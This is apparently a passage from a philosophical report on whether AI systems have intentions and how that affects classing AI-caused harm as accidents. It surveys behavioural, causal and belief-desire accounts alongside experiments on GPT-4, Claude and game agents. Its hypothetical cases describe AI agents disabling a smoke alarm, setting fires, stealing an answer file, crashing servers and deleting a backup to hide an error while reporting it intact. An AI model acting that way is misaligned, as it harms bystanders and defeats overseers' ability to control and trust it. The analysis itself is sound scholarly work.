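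The behavioural and subjective definitions of intention provably agree under two assumptions. The system has to be robustly optimal, meaning that it would choose the best policy under any intervention in its environment. It must also prefer its policy to the alternative only when that policy is strictly better. Without the second assumption, the behavioural test can miss an intention that the subjective one finds. For example, an agent that already has the answer file does equally well by working honestly and by stealing, so if it breaks ties at random it may steal again.

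### Tests on a game-playing agent and on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to results that di Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin, which is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin right away did not change the agent's behaviour, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin, even though its designers wanted it to. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which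 would be infeasible. The first agent's result therefore shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

They also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by giving it a prompt, adding a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checking whether the meaning of its answer changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help.

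In another test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". When the user asked for breakfast ideas, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting. If the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting, so it had not been trying to make the user say "apple". When its instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to make the user say "monkey" and moved on once the user had said it.

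The last test gave a questionable result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. According to the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have understood all along, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to harmlessness relative to helpfulness, in which case it may have intended to teach him.

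These demonstrations are thin evidence, since the paper prints a single exchange for each prompt and gives no rates. The banana test is the most convincing because the outcome was a word in the conversation, which the experimenters could supply themselves. They could only claim that an ambulance had been sent or that the user had been taught about explosives, and the claim also gave GPT-4 new information and new words to react to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a language model that only talks has no clear line between acting and communicating, and suggests studying more complex agents instead. An agent that works with files and servers is easier to test this way, because an experimenter can put the answer file in its folder without mentioning it.

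### Unknown utilities and impossible interventions

The subjective definition needs the agent's utility function, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that real agents do not have complete ones. The definition also depends on what the agent would prefer in situations that could never occur. For example, Ashton asks whether the plane owner should be assigned the utility of the insurance money in a world where the insurer pays out and the plane never explodes.

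An animal's goals are at least easy to guess, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs.

The behavioural definition does not rely on a utility function, but it requires interventions. Some of these are impossible after an incident, because the outside server is no longer in the same state or because nobody would allow a second attack on it. Others are impossible in principle, when two effects of an act always occur together. An investigator might use a simulation, but this works only if the system treats the simulation as it treated the real server.

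*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a different method for analysing an incident afterwards. It computes two numbers from the recorded run, an "intention quotient" and a measure of the agent's agency. If these are inconclusive, an algorithm generates a batch of scenarios close to the recorded one, computes the numbers for each, and combines them. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit set by the user. This suits investigators better than Ward and colleagues' method in one respect, because it treats intention as something for which evidence accumulates. But someone still has to decide which scenarios count as close and how much evidence is enough.

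### Very simple optimisers

Under the behavioural definition, a thermostat can have an intention. It does not switch on if another heater guarantees that the room is at 20 degrees, so when it does switch on, it counts as intending the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but say it is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. This leaves the cut-off to whoever applies the definition.

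Crediting simple machines with intentions changes whether a harm counts as an accident only when the harm is part of what the machine regulates. If somebody sets a greenhouse thermostat too high and the plants die, the thermostat would still have switched on if the plants had been certain to die anyway. It therefore did not intend to kill them, whether or not it intended to heat the air. A bird scarer that fires whenever it detects a bird, and stops once the bird is dead, would be a harder case.

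Systems trained by model-free reinforcement learning are harder to judge. They try actions and repeat those that earn reward, without learning to predict what the actions will lead to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether such a system can meet the philosopher Antony Duff's legal definition of intention, under which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't require planning. A system rewarded for an outcome could be said to want it, and training makes it more likely to choose the acts that lead there. The paper concedes that calling this tendency a belief may be a stretch, since the system has no model of what will follow.

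Ashton is also fairly willing to attribute intention to model-free systems, reasoning that their expected rewards amount to implicit plans. The exception is early training, when a system tries acts more or less at random to see what happens. It is difficult to say that the system intends the results, so any damage it does at this stage is an accident, even if the accident definition excludes harm that a machine intends.

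The behavioural test can separate habit from purpose in a trained system. Suppose training has made an agent open the answer file at the start of every exam. If it opens the file even when it already has the answers, then by this test it did not intend to get them. That is defensible for a reflex, but the same reasoning would also excuse an agent whose developers had trained it so thoroughly to steal that it no longer checked whether it needed to.

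### Whose goal it was

GPT-4 tried to elicit the word "banana" because it was instructed to. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a study of deception in language models, argues that such behaviour is not enough to show agency, which it defines as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. A model's answer depends on its training and its input, so an objective that came entirely from outside the model could explain the answer just as well. None of the experimental designs the study tried could show that a deceptive objective was the model's own.

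Ward and colleagues' definition does not depend on where a goal came from. That seems right for classifying an accident, since a hired arsonist intends the fire even though the client thought of it. Where the goal came from does affect whether other people also intended the harm. If the person who wrote the prompt asked for the harm, they intended it, and the event is not an accident even on the operator reading. If they asked only for a high score, they may have intended nothing worse.

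### One harm under two descriptions

A causal test can only classify outcomes that the model represents as variables, so its result depends on which variables the modeler chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Pulling a lever sends it onto a side track that loops back to the main one, but the trolley will stop when it hits a man standing on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intended to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, the person intended to kill him.

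The warehouse robot that burned pallets to clear them raises the same problem. By the causal test, as by the intentional stance, the robot intended the burning but not the owner's loss of money, since it would have lit the pallets even if the owner had already written them off. The American military's wording requires the damage to be unintentional, so the fire is a mishap if the damage is the lost money, but not if it is the burnt pallets.

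Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The choice of variables then depends on how the agent divides up the world, which is better than leaving it to whoever draws the diagram. But an investigator would need to find out whether the robot distinguishes burnt pallets from lost money, and the robot's behaviour may never show this.

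### Which harms come out as deliberate

Under a causal test, a system causes a harm deliberately when the harm is one of its ends, or a means without which its act would not serve those ends. The table applies this test to the cases so far and adds Ashton's definition of oblique intent. The battery-store robot meets that definition because it was almost certain that the fire would happen.

| Harm | If the harm were going to happen anyway | Directly intended | Obliquely intended |
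|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm disabled | The robot would leave the power alone | Yes | Does not apply |
| Later fire from a faulty charger | The robot would still cut the power | No | No, it did not foresee the fire |
| Pallets burnt to clear the bay | The robot would not light them | Yes | Does not apply |
| Battery store burnt | The robot would still divert the power | No | Yes |
| Server crashed by taking the file | The agent would still take the file | No | Only if it was almost certain of the crash |

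The causal test gives the same results as the intentional stance for the alarm, the charger fire and the pallets. By the causal test, the robot did not directly intend the fire in the battery store, a case the stance left unclear. On the any-agent reading, that fire is therefore still an accident unless "unintended" also excludes oblique intent.

That choice could affect whether a large share of the harm AI systems do counts as accidental. A system indifferent to people's safety will directly intend to hurt them only when hurting them helps it reach its goal, and Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect of pursuing something else. If only direct intent counts, such harm is an accident even when the system foresees and ignores it.

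## Belief, desire and plan: intention as a state inside the system

The intentional stance and the behavioural version of the causal test both judge a system by what it does. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is a problem for both. As Millière and Buckner (2026) recount in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, it holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant table of all possible exchanges for a matching reply. If the warehouse robot worked this way, its table would include an entry for cutting the smoke alarm's power whenever the alarm stopped its work, and another for what to do instead when the cable was out of reach. The robot would pass every behavioural test an investigator could set, but it would never have wanted the bay clear or decided to silence the alarm, because nothing happens inside it except a search. Philosophers who take an intention to be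 a state of the agent would say that this robot intended nothing, and that an investigator has to find out what produced the behaviour.

Most of the conditions an inner state must meet to count as an intention come from three works, although the earliest is by a philosopher who did not think of intention as an inner state.

### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that calls for a reason for acting and not just a cause. "I killed him because he killed my brother" gives a reason, while "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives only a cause. The question doesn't apply if the person did not know he was doing it, but it does apply if he did it for no particular reason.

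A single action has many descriptions, and the person may know only some of them. Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps water into a house's supply to poison the people inside. He is moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the supply and poisoning the inhabitants. Each description answers the question "Why?" about the one before, so Anscombe thinks each is an intention in the action. If the pump also squeaks, "making it squeak" is a true description too, but it answers no such question and is not part of the series.

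Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to look. She compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the basket differ, the detective corrects his list and the shopper corrects the basket (Thompson 1998). An intention is like the shopper's list, because the world is supposed to match it.

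She gives another condition that is easy to turn into a test. A person who accepts that an action won't achieve a goal cannot claim to be acting for that goal. If the warehouse robot learns that the alarm has a backup battery, agrees that cutting the power won't silence it, and cuts the power anyway, then silencing the alarm is not its reason, even if it says so.

Anscombe held that calling an action intentional does not describe an extra feature the action has when it happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), most philosophers since have instead explained intentional action by a mental state. Her conditions for intentional action are still useful on that approach, since a machine could fail to meet any one of them.

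### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) is the classic statement of the belief-desire account. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of notes from the University of Notre Dame, divides the view into two claims. First, an agent's reason for an action consists of a pro-attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of some kind, together with the belief that this action is of that kind. Second, that pair causes the action. A man who turns on a light may unknowingly alert a burglar. He turns on the light intentionally, because he wants it on and believes the switch will do it, but he has no such desire or belief about alerting the burglar.

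Davidson had a good argument that reasons cause actions. People usually have several reasons for what they do but act on only one, and he thought only a causal account could explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* sets out. The warehouse robot might have a standing instruction to save electricity as well as an unfinished job. Cutting the alarm's power serves both, but the robot silenced the alarm on purpose only if the job caused it to cut the power.

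A belief and desire can cause an act without making it intentional. In one well-known kind of counterexample, a man intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. He shakes because he intends to, but he does not do it intentionally. The same could happen in a machine. Suppose the robot works out a plan to silence the alarm, the long calculation overheats its charging point, and the heat blows the fuse that feeds the alarm. The robot's belief and desire have caused the alarm to go silent, but an engineer would call this a malfunction. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can say in general which causal paths make an act intentional, but an investigator who can trace the path in a particular case can often tell whether the act was intentional.

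Davidson later saw that his account left out intentions about the future. Someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, so there is no action yet for the belief and desire to cause.

### Plans that resist revision

Bratman (1987) developed the planning account from these cases. It treats intentions as parts of plans that people fill in as they go. On his view, an intention is more than the strongest desire because it includes a commitment. A woman who decides on Monday to repaint her kitchen on Saturday stops weighing whether to do it, though a leak in the ceiling would be a good reason to reconsider. She has to work out when to buy the paint, and she turns down a weekend at the coast. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes plans as settling practical issues, posing problems of means, filtering the solutions and guiding action.

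He argues that people work like this partly because thinking takes time. A plan lets them decide while they can think clearly, and coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. It works only if their intentions are consistent with one another and with their beliefs, and if they also intend the steps they think are necessary to carry it out.

The idea soon reached computer science. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, sketched an architecture for an artificial agent that has limited time to think. By default, the agent rules out options that are incompatible with its current plans, but a separate mechanism lets some of them through. The belief-desire-intention architectures of the 1990s treated intention as a primitive notion alongside belief and desire, not defined in terms of them. An engineer can point to where such a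 program stores its intentions. Nobody designed such a place in a language model, so if the model has anything like an intention, training produced it and researchers have to find it.

### A checklist

The three accounts give seven conditions that a machine could pass or fail.

| Condition | Source | A machine fails if |
|---|---|---|
| It acts for a reason | Anscombe | The only answer to "Why?" is a cause, such as a fault |
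| It knows what it is doing without observing itself | Anscombe | It can only infer its aim from its own log |
| It wants something and believes the act will serve it | Davidson | It lacks the want or the belief |
| The want and the belief cause the act in the right way | Davidson | They exist, but something else produces the act |
| It has settled on one option | Bratman | Rival options go on steering it |
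| The choice guides later reasoning | Bratman | It neither looks for means nor rules anything out |
| The choice persists | Bratman | Irrelevant changes make it drop the aim |

No single account requires all seven. An investigator who follows Davidson needs only the want, the belief and the causal link. Bratman's three conditions describe a planner, and he accepts that people also act intentionally on the spur of the moment.

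### Beliefs are easier to find than wants

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein approached the question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by asking whether the models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representation is strong. In one study they use, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of Othello moves without describing the board or the rules, and it learned to make legal moves. The researchers then trained probes on the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Millière and Buckner warn that a probe on its own shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it, so researchers also need to alter the internal state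 and see whether the behaviour changes. Goldstein and Levinstein cite other experiments in which it does.

They are much less sure about dispositions to act. They propose testing whether a model's writing is stable enough that goals best explain it. They see signs of sufficiently rich planning in how models play in game environments, but do not find the data decisive. On the checklist, then, the evidence is stronger for the belief in Davidson's pair than for the desire. This matters for accidents because a system may represent a harm accurately and still have no aim that the harm serves.

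Training a language model to predict the next word doesn't mean it cannot have aims, though people often argue that it does. Millière and Buckner call this argument the redescription fallacy. It treats the training objective as a full description of what the trained system does, and it ignores the later training that adapts a model to other purposes. Rejecting the argument doesn't show that models have aims.

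### What Williams asks of an intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams looked for intentions themselves in a paper called "Intention-like representations in language models?", and explained it in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* while it was still under review. He starts from five properties that philosophers associate with intentions:

- Directive function: the state works to change the world, as the shopper's list does, and not to describe it.
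- Distality: it can concern something far off, such as retiring, as well as the next second.
- Abstraction: it can be vague, such as getting a well-paid job, or as exact as a dance step.
- Commitment: it chooses between options and then stays put.
- Planning: it shapes other intentions, by demanding means and excluding what conflicts.

The last two properties come largely from Bratman. Williams doesn't treat the list as a definition, and he thinks a state can have each property to some degree. Other researchers hope for a clearer result. Friedman and Duede describe a method that calls an internal state an intention if it plays the role of an intention and not that of a belief or a desire, but they doubt the method.

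Williams tested two kinds of internal state. Eric Todd and colleagues found the first, which they call function vectors. They gave a model pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", then the word "up". The model answered "down", and a particular pattern of its internal activity represented the task of finding an opposite. When they copied this pattern into the model while it was processing only the word "common", it produced "rare". Separate patterns represent translating English into Spanish and matching countries with capitals.

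### A rhyme chosen in advance

The second case comes from research Anthropic published in 2025 on its own model, Claude. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude might have improvised word by word and found a rhyme at the end, or it might have picked the rhyme first and written towards it.

To find out, the researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that stand for something. A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. Activating it made the second line likely to end in "rabbit", and suppressing it made that ending unlikely. The feature also influenced the earlier words in the line, so that they led up to the ending. The network also had something like means and ends, since a feature for rhyming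 with "it" activated several suitable endings.

Williams calls the overall result a mixed bag. Both kinds of state do fairly well on distality, abstraction and planning. They also seem to direct behaviour, with two complications. First, while a model is still reading the prompt, the same pattern may only be describing the text. Second, some philosophers think a state has a directive function only if some process selected it to direct, as evolution selected hearts to pump blood, and a model that has learned only to predict other people's text may steer its own writing only as a side effect.

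Language models do worst on commitment. While Claude was writing a rhyming line, its features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" were active together, and all of them influenced the line. Claude also picks each word partly at random from those it rates likely, so another attempt could end on "habit". Williams suspects that the problem is built into current architectures, because a model can do the task well enough by being biased towards several endings at once.

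Friedman and Duede's reply, that people also keep a backup in mind, seems only partly right. A backup plan normally waits until the first plan fails, whereas the competing rhymes all influence the sentence as Claude writes it. Bratman discusses a closer human case, a person who pursues two goals, knows he can't achieve both, and hopes to achieve one. Bratman says this person intends to try for each but doesn't intend to achieve either. That is a fair description of Claude if the rhymes compete until the last word. But only a few words separate the feature from the ending, and one couplet can't show how the same model behaves over a task that lasts all day.

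### Newer evidence

Later work has looked beyond single sentences, but researchers often mean different things when they say that a model "plans", as the LessWrong review *Axes of Planning in LLMs* points out.

Sarti, Arghal and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent built on the model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a two-dimensional grid towards a goal. They analysed the model's internal representations and compared its moves with the best possible ones, on grids that varied in size and number of obstacles. The agent did worse on harder grids, but altering a grid without making it harder did not make it do worse. This is some evidence of persistence, since the agent kept its aim over many moves and through changes that ought not to matter. However, the environment was very small, and the experimenters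 chose the goal.

The Anthropic paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives some reason to doubt that every language model must fail Anscombe's condition about self-knowledge. A model that explains its own action seems to be in the detective's position, reading the transcript and guessing. But when researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and asked what it noticed, in some scenarios it reported the intrusion and correctly named the concept. Models could also sometimes recall their earlier internal states and tell them apart from text they had been given. These abilities fall far short of knowing what one is doing, and the paper warns that conversation alone cannot separate real introspection from invention. An agent's own explanation of why it did harm is therefore weak evidence.

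Williams seems to have since become more confident about at least some models. "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", which he wrote with five colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art and argues that all three may arise in some generative models, according to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page.

### Agents that write their plans down

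A language model on its own carries no memory from one conversation to the next. Many AI agents run the model inside a program that keeps files and consults them before each step. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that such agents have beliefs and desires according to nearly every leading theory.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a program that uses GPT-3.5 and records what it observes. The model rates these observations for importance, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which the resident can revise if circumstances change. One resident started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

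Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the theories one at a time. Dispositionalists hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the party planner had that disposition. Interpretationists should agree, because little besides the party connects a day's worth of its conversations. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, which would make an unconscious agent a borderline believer. Only some theories exclude unconscious agents altogether, including the view that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of getting it.

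Davidson's causal condition is easier to check here than inside a neural network, because the desire is a sentence in a file that the program feeds to the model. A sentence listed under "goals" doesn't meet the condition if the model ignores it. To test this, an investigator can delete or replace the line about silencing alarms and rerun the agent. If the robot still disables alarms, the line wasn't causing it to.

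### Does a changeable goal count as a commitment?

The case against attributing intentions to AI models is that their goals change too easily. A model that plans a party under one prompt will plan a burglary in a game under another, and Friedman and Duede report that a long conversation can shift both what a model says and what it chooses. On Bratman's account, a planner keeps to her decision unless she has a good reason to reconsider it. A goal that disappears when someone rewords the instructions seems more like a passing state than an intention.

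A new prompt can be a good reason to drop a plan, however. An employee who drops a project because her manager has cancelled it was still committed to it the day before. Change without a good reason does count against commitment, for instance when an agent abandons its task because the instructions now use a different font or mention the weather. Such behaviour would fail the persistence condition, but there is little evidence so far on whether AI systems behave this way.

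The case that an AI agent has intentions is stronger when it works from a written plan. Suppose that an agent decides on Monday to move a company's records to a new server, writes down the steps, and is still working through them on Thursday. Because every session begins with the plan, the agent does not reconsider whether to move the records. It looks for ways to carry out the next step and rejects options that would conflict with it. This behavior meets most of Bratman's requirements for an intention. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, which could count against its having an intention, but people rely on diaries and contracts in much the same way. We would still say that a woman intended to see the dentist if she needed her calendar to remind her.

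A better objection is that an agent might reread its goal at every step, work out the best plan from scratch, and happen to reach the same answer each time. It would look steady without being committed to anything. To tell the difference, an experimenter could offer it a slightly better route halfway through. A committed agent will mostly ignore the small improvement, while one that recalculates will switch. The ideal agent in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal test, which always takes the act with the highest expected utility, would switch every time. By Bratman's standard it would have fewer intentions than a slower, less perfect machine, since plans exist partly to save an agent from recalculating.

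### Unintended and unintentional harm

On the belief-desire account, a system does harm deliberately when it wants something, believes that doing the harm will bring it about, and acts because of both. If the warehouse robots have those states, the account gives the same results as the causal test, with the dead alarm and the burnt pallets counted as deliberate and the charger fire as an accident. The robot that works from a table has no beliefs or wants, so even the dead alarm was an accident on its part, whatever the author of the table may have intended.

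Philosophers disagree about cases like that of the robot that took power from the battery store, nearly certain that a fire would follow. Anscombe considers a man who knows that the water he is pumping contains poison but says that he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. She says his answer is not among those that mark an action as intentional, though she also asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Gilbert Harman and Bratman, holds instead that the man in a very similar case poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend to.

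If that is right, "unintended" and "unintentional" mean different things, and accident definitions use both. If the robot's intentions count, the battery fire would be an accident under the IAEA's definition, which covers an "unintended event", but not under the American military's standard, which covers "unintentional" death, injury or damage. The drafters almost certainly did not have this in mind, and a court or a safety board would probably treat the two words as the same. But anyone who wants a definition to cover harm that a machine foresaw and ignored should say so directly.

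Bratman's case of incompatible goals leads to the same distinction. Suppose an agent needs a file from either of two servers and attacks both, knowing that the first to crash will lock the other. It intends to try to crash each server, but it does not intend to crash either one. When one crashes, the agent has still crashed it intentionally.

A strict planning account seems too lenient. It would class nearly all harm by a bare language model as accidental, because the model never settles on a plan. But a person who hits someone in a sudden temper has made no plan either, and we don't call that an accident. Davidson's conditions are the better guide for a single act, while Bratman's are more useful for a long series of acts, where an investigator wants to know whether they served one aim.

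### The model, the run or the agent

The intention could belong to the model, a run or the agent. The model is the trained network, which may serve millions of users. A run is one use of the network, from a prompt to the end of the answer. The agent is the program that starts the runs, together with its notes and tools.

Claude's choice of "rabbit" belongs to a single run of the model, because the feature became active during that couplet and had no further role once the line was finished. The model itself has only a tendency to choose rhymes in advance, much as a person can be inclined to plan without currently having a plan. Goldstein and Levinstein also separate the two levels, assigning questions about representation mainly to the language model and questions about action mainly to the chatbot built on it.

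A plan that lasts for days belongs most naturally to the agent as a whole, rather than to any one run. Suppose one run decides to hide an error and writes "delete Tuesday's backup" in the notes. The next run reads the line and deletes the backup, with no record of why. The second run did not know it was hiding an error, so Anscombe's question "Why?" does not apply to its action under that description. The first run had that aim but deleted nothing, so only the agent both had the aim and carried it out. Anscombe describes a man who directs a building project without seeing it and still knows what he is doing through his orders. The notes play the same role as those orders.

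On this view, if the company replaces the model on Wednesday and the new one reads the same notes and carries on, the intention has survived the replacement, just as a committee can keep to a plan after all its members have changed. An investigator who preserves the model but wipes the notes may therefore have destroyed the intention she was looking for. A harmful plan in one agent's files is also no evidence that other agents built on the same model share it, unless the model tends to write such plans whenever it meets a similar obstacle.

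## The view that only people intend

Sceptics think that only people, or people and some animals, have intentions. They think an AI agent intends nothing, even if it meets most of the conditions that planning theorists set for an intention by writing down a plan and following it for days. On this view, a machine that seems to have an intention has borrowed it, is playing a part, or is producing text that people read as purposeful. Five arguments lead to this view, and someone can accept one of them and reject the rest.

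### Borrowed aims

Philosophers say a state has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, and derived intentionality if it is about something only because people use or interpret it that way. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, contrasts a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer with a wrong reading has only malfunctioned, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who look at it.

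The American philosopher John Searle thought that computers are in the thermometer's position. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program consists of manipulating symbols by their shapes, and that this is never enough to make the symbols mean anything to whoever manipulates them. He concludes that no computer has original intentionality just because of the program it runs. If intending a fire requires a state that is about fire, the program does not supply an intention either. Searle says we describe machines as purposeful because "our tools are extensions of our purposes", and so we say that an automatic door knows when to open.

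Searle supports the second premise with a thought experiment. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when others come in. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions about a story, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

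The best-known reply, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone says that his head now contains a second subsystem that does understand it, he replies that this subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". Defenders of the systems reply deny this, so neither side has given the other a reason to change its view.

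A reply more relevant to accidents is to ask which person the machine's aim came from. The warehouse robot cut the power to silence the smoke alarm, but the firm wanted the loading bay clear and the alarm on, and nobody there wanted it silenced. Lederman and Mahowald ran into the same difficulty with "Marion Starlight", a name that the model used before any person had. Searle can answer that nobody needs to have had the aim, because observers attribute it to the robot as they attribute knowledge to the door. He then has to explain why attributing an aim to the robot works so well for predicting what it does. With the door, though, anyone who knows about the photocell can predict just as well without the word "knows".

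### Commitments of one's own

Keshet's own argument is about responsibility. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible for anything.
2. Bearing commitments takes original intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent with both has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither.
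5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Someone who deceives another person commits herself to that course and has to answer for it, unlike someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure. Keshet likens a language model's output to the seizure because of how models produce text. At each step a model gives a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one), and software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet points out that this randomness does not make anybody the author of the result, though it may look like choosing. He thinks the same of reasoning models, which may draft several solutions and keep the most frequent one, because they don't recognise a reason as a reason at any stage.

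Keshet is right about randomness, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. He means it to hold even for software that always picks the most probable token, which involves no random draw. Randomness doesn't rule out a purpose either. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two routes to work still intends to get to work. If the robot cuts the alarm's power in 95 of 100 reruns, with differently worded reasoning each time, the sampling changed the wording, but something more stable led to the act.

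Keshet's deeper claim is that statistical patterns account for everything a model does, so reasons play no part. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments of this form. It predates Keshet's paper, but the two tests it proposes fit his fourth premise. The first is whether the debunking explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting either means rejecting the other. An account of someone's neurons doesn't usually compete with the explanation that she wanted coffee, so a sceptic has to say why "it predicts the next token" should compete with "it wanted the file". Predicting the next token well can itself take reasoning, for instance when the text is a syllogism missing its last word.

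The second test is whether the debunking explanation is better. It is simpler because it doesn't refer to wants. But it fits whatever the model does, so it doesn't help predict what the model will do next, while a claim about what the model wants at least rules out some behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues think this weakness outweighs the explanation's simplicity.

Keshet's account also commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it leaves out the training that follows the first stage. He says that a model samples its own output only once training is over, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Lin (*Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026) points out that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Lin adds that when a program lets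 the model use tools and feeds the results back to it, predicting the next token can amount to a policy for choosing actions. Lin still denies that these systems have unified beliefs or intentions, and would keep such words for carefully specified functional roles.

As further evidence, Keshet notes that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another. He thinks it cannot reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding too much from such failures. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody infers that they cannot reason. People are also inconsistent about promises, defending them on one day and breaking them on another.

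None of these replies addresses the ability to regard an action as one's own. A model may well lack that ability, and if it does and Keshet's first two premises are right, his conclusion follows.

### Words without a speaker

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) also starts from two premises: words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models cannot have those intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say she spoke falsely, even though there is a bat in the window, because her intention determined what "bat" meant.

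They do not require a speaker to think about her intentions. An implicit intention, as they define it, is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. For Sita it is enough that her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the sports equipment, led her to speak. They argue that language models lack even this:

- Models break text into tokens chosen for efficiency, which often don't match units of meaning.
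- The code for "bat" is the same whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same type of network can learn from brain scans or protein data, and has no way of registering that it is dealing with language.
- Training is token prediction from start to finish.

If a model has any implicit intention, they conclude, it intends to predict a token.

On this view, an investigator who found the line "delete Tuesday's backup" in an agent's files would not have found a plan. Nor would the agent have lied if it deleted the backup and then reported it intact. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's text to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence. A passer-by may find meaning in the trail, but only by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

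Other philosophers have attacked the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Lucy, who had never heard of Peano until she read on a website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, but Lucy is still talking about Peano, because the name has a history of use in her community. Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason why language models should not inherit names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor when using it, despite the name's history, so inheriting a name takes at least an intention to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some very thin intention may be necessary, but see no clear argument that a model can't have one.

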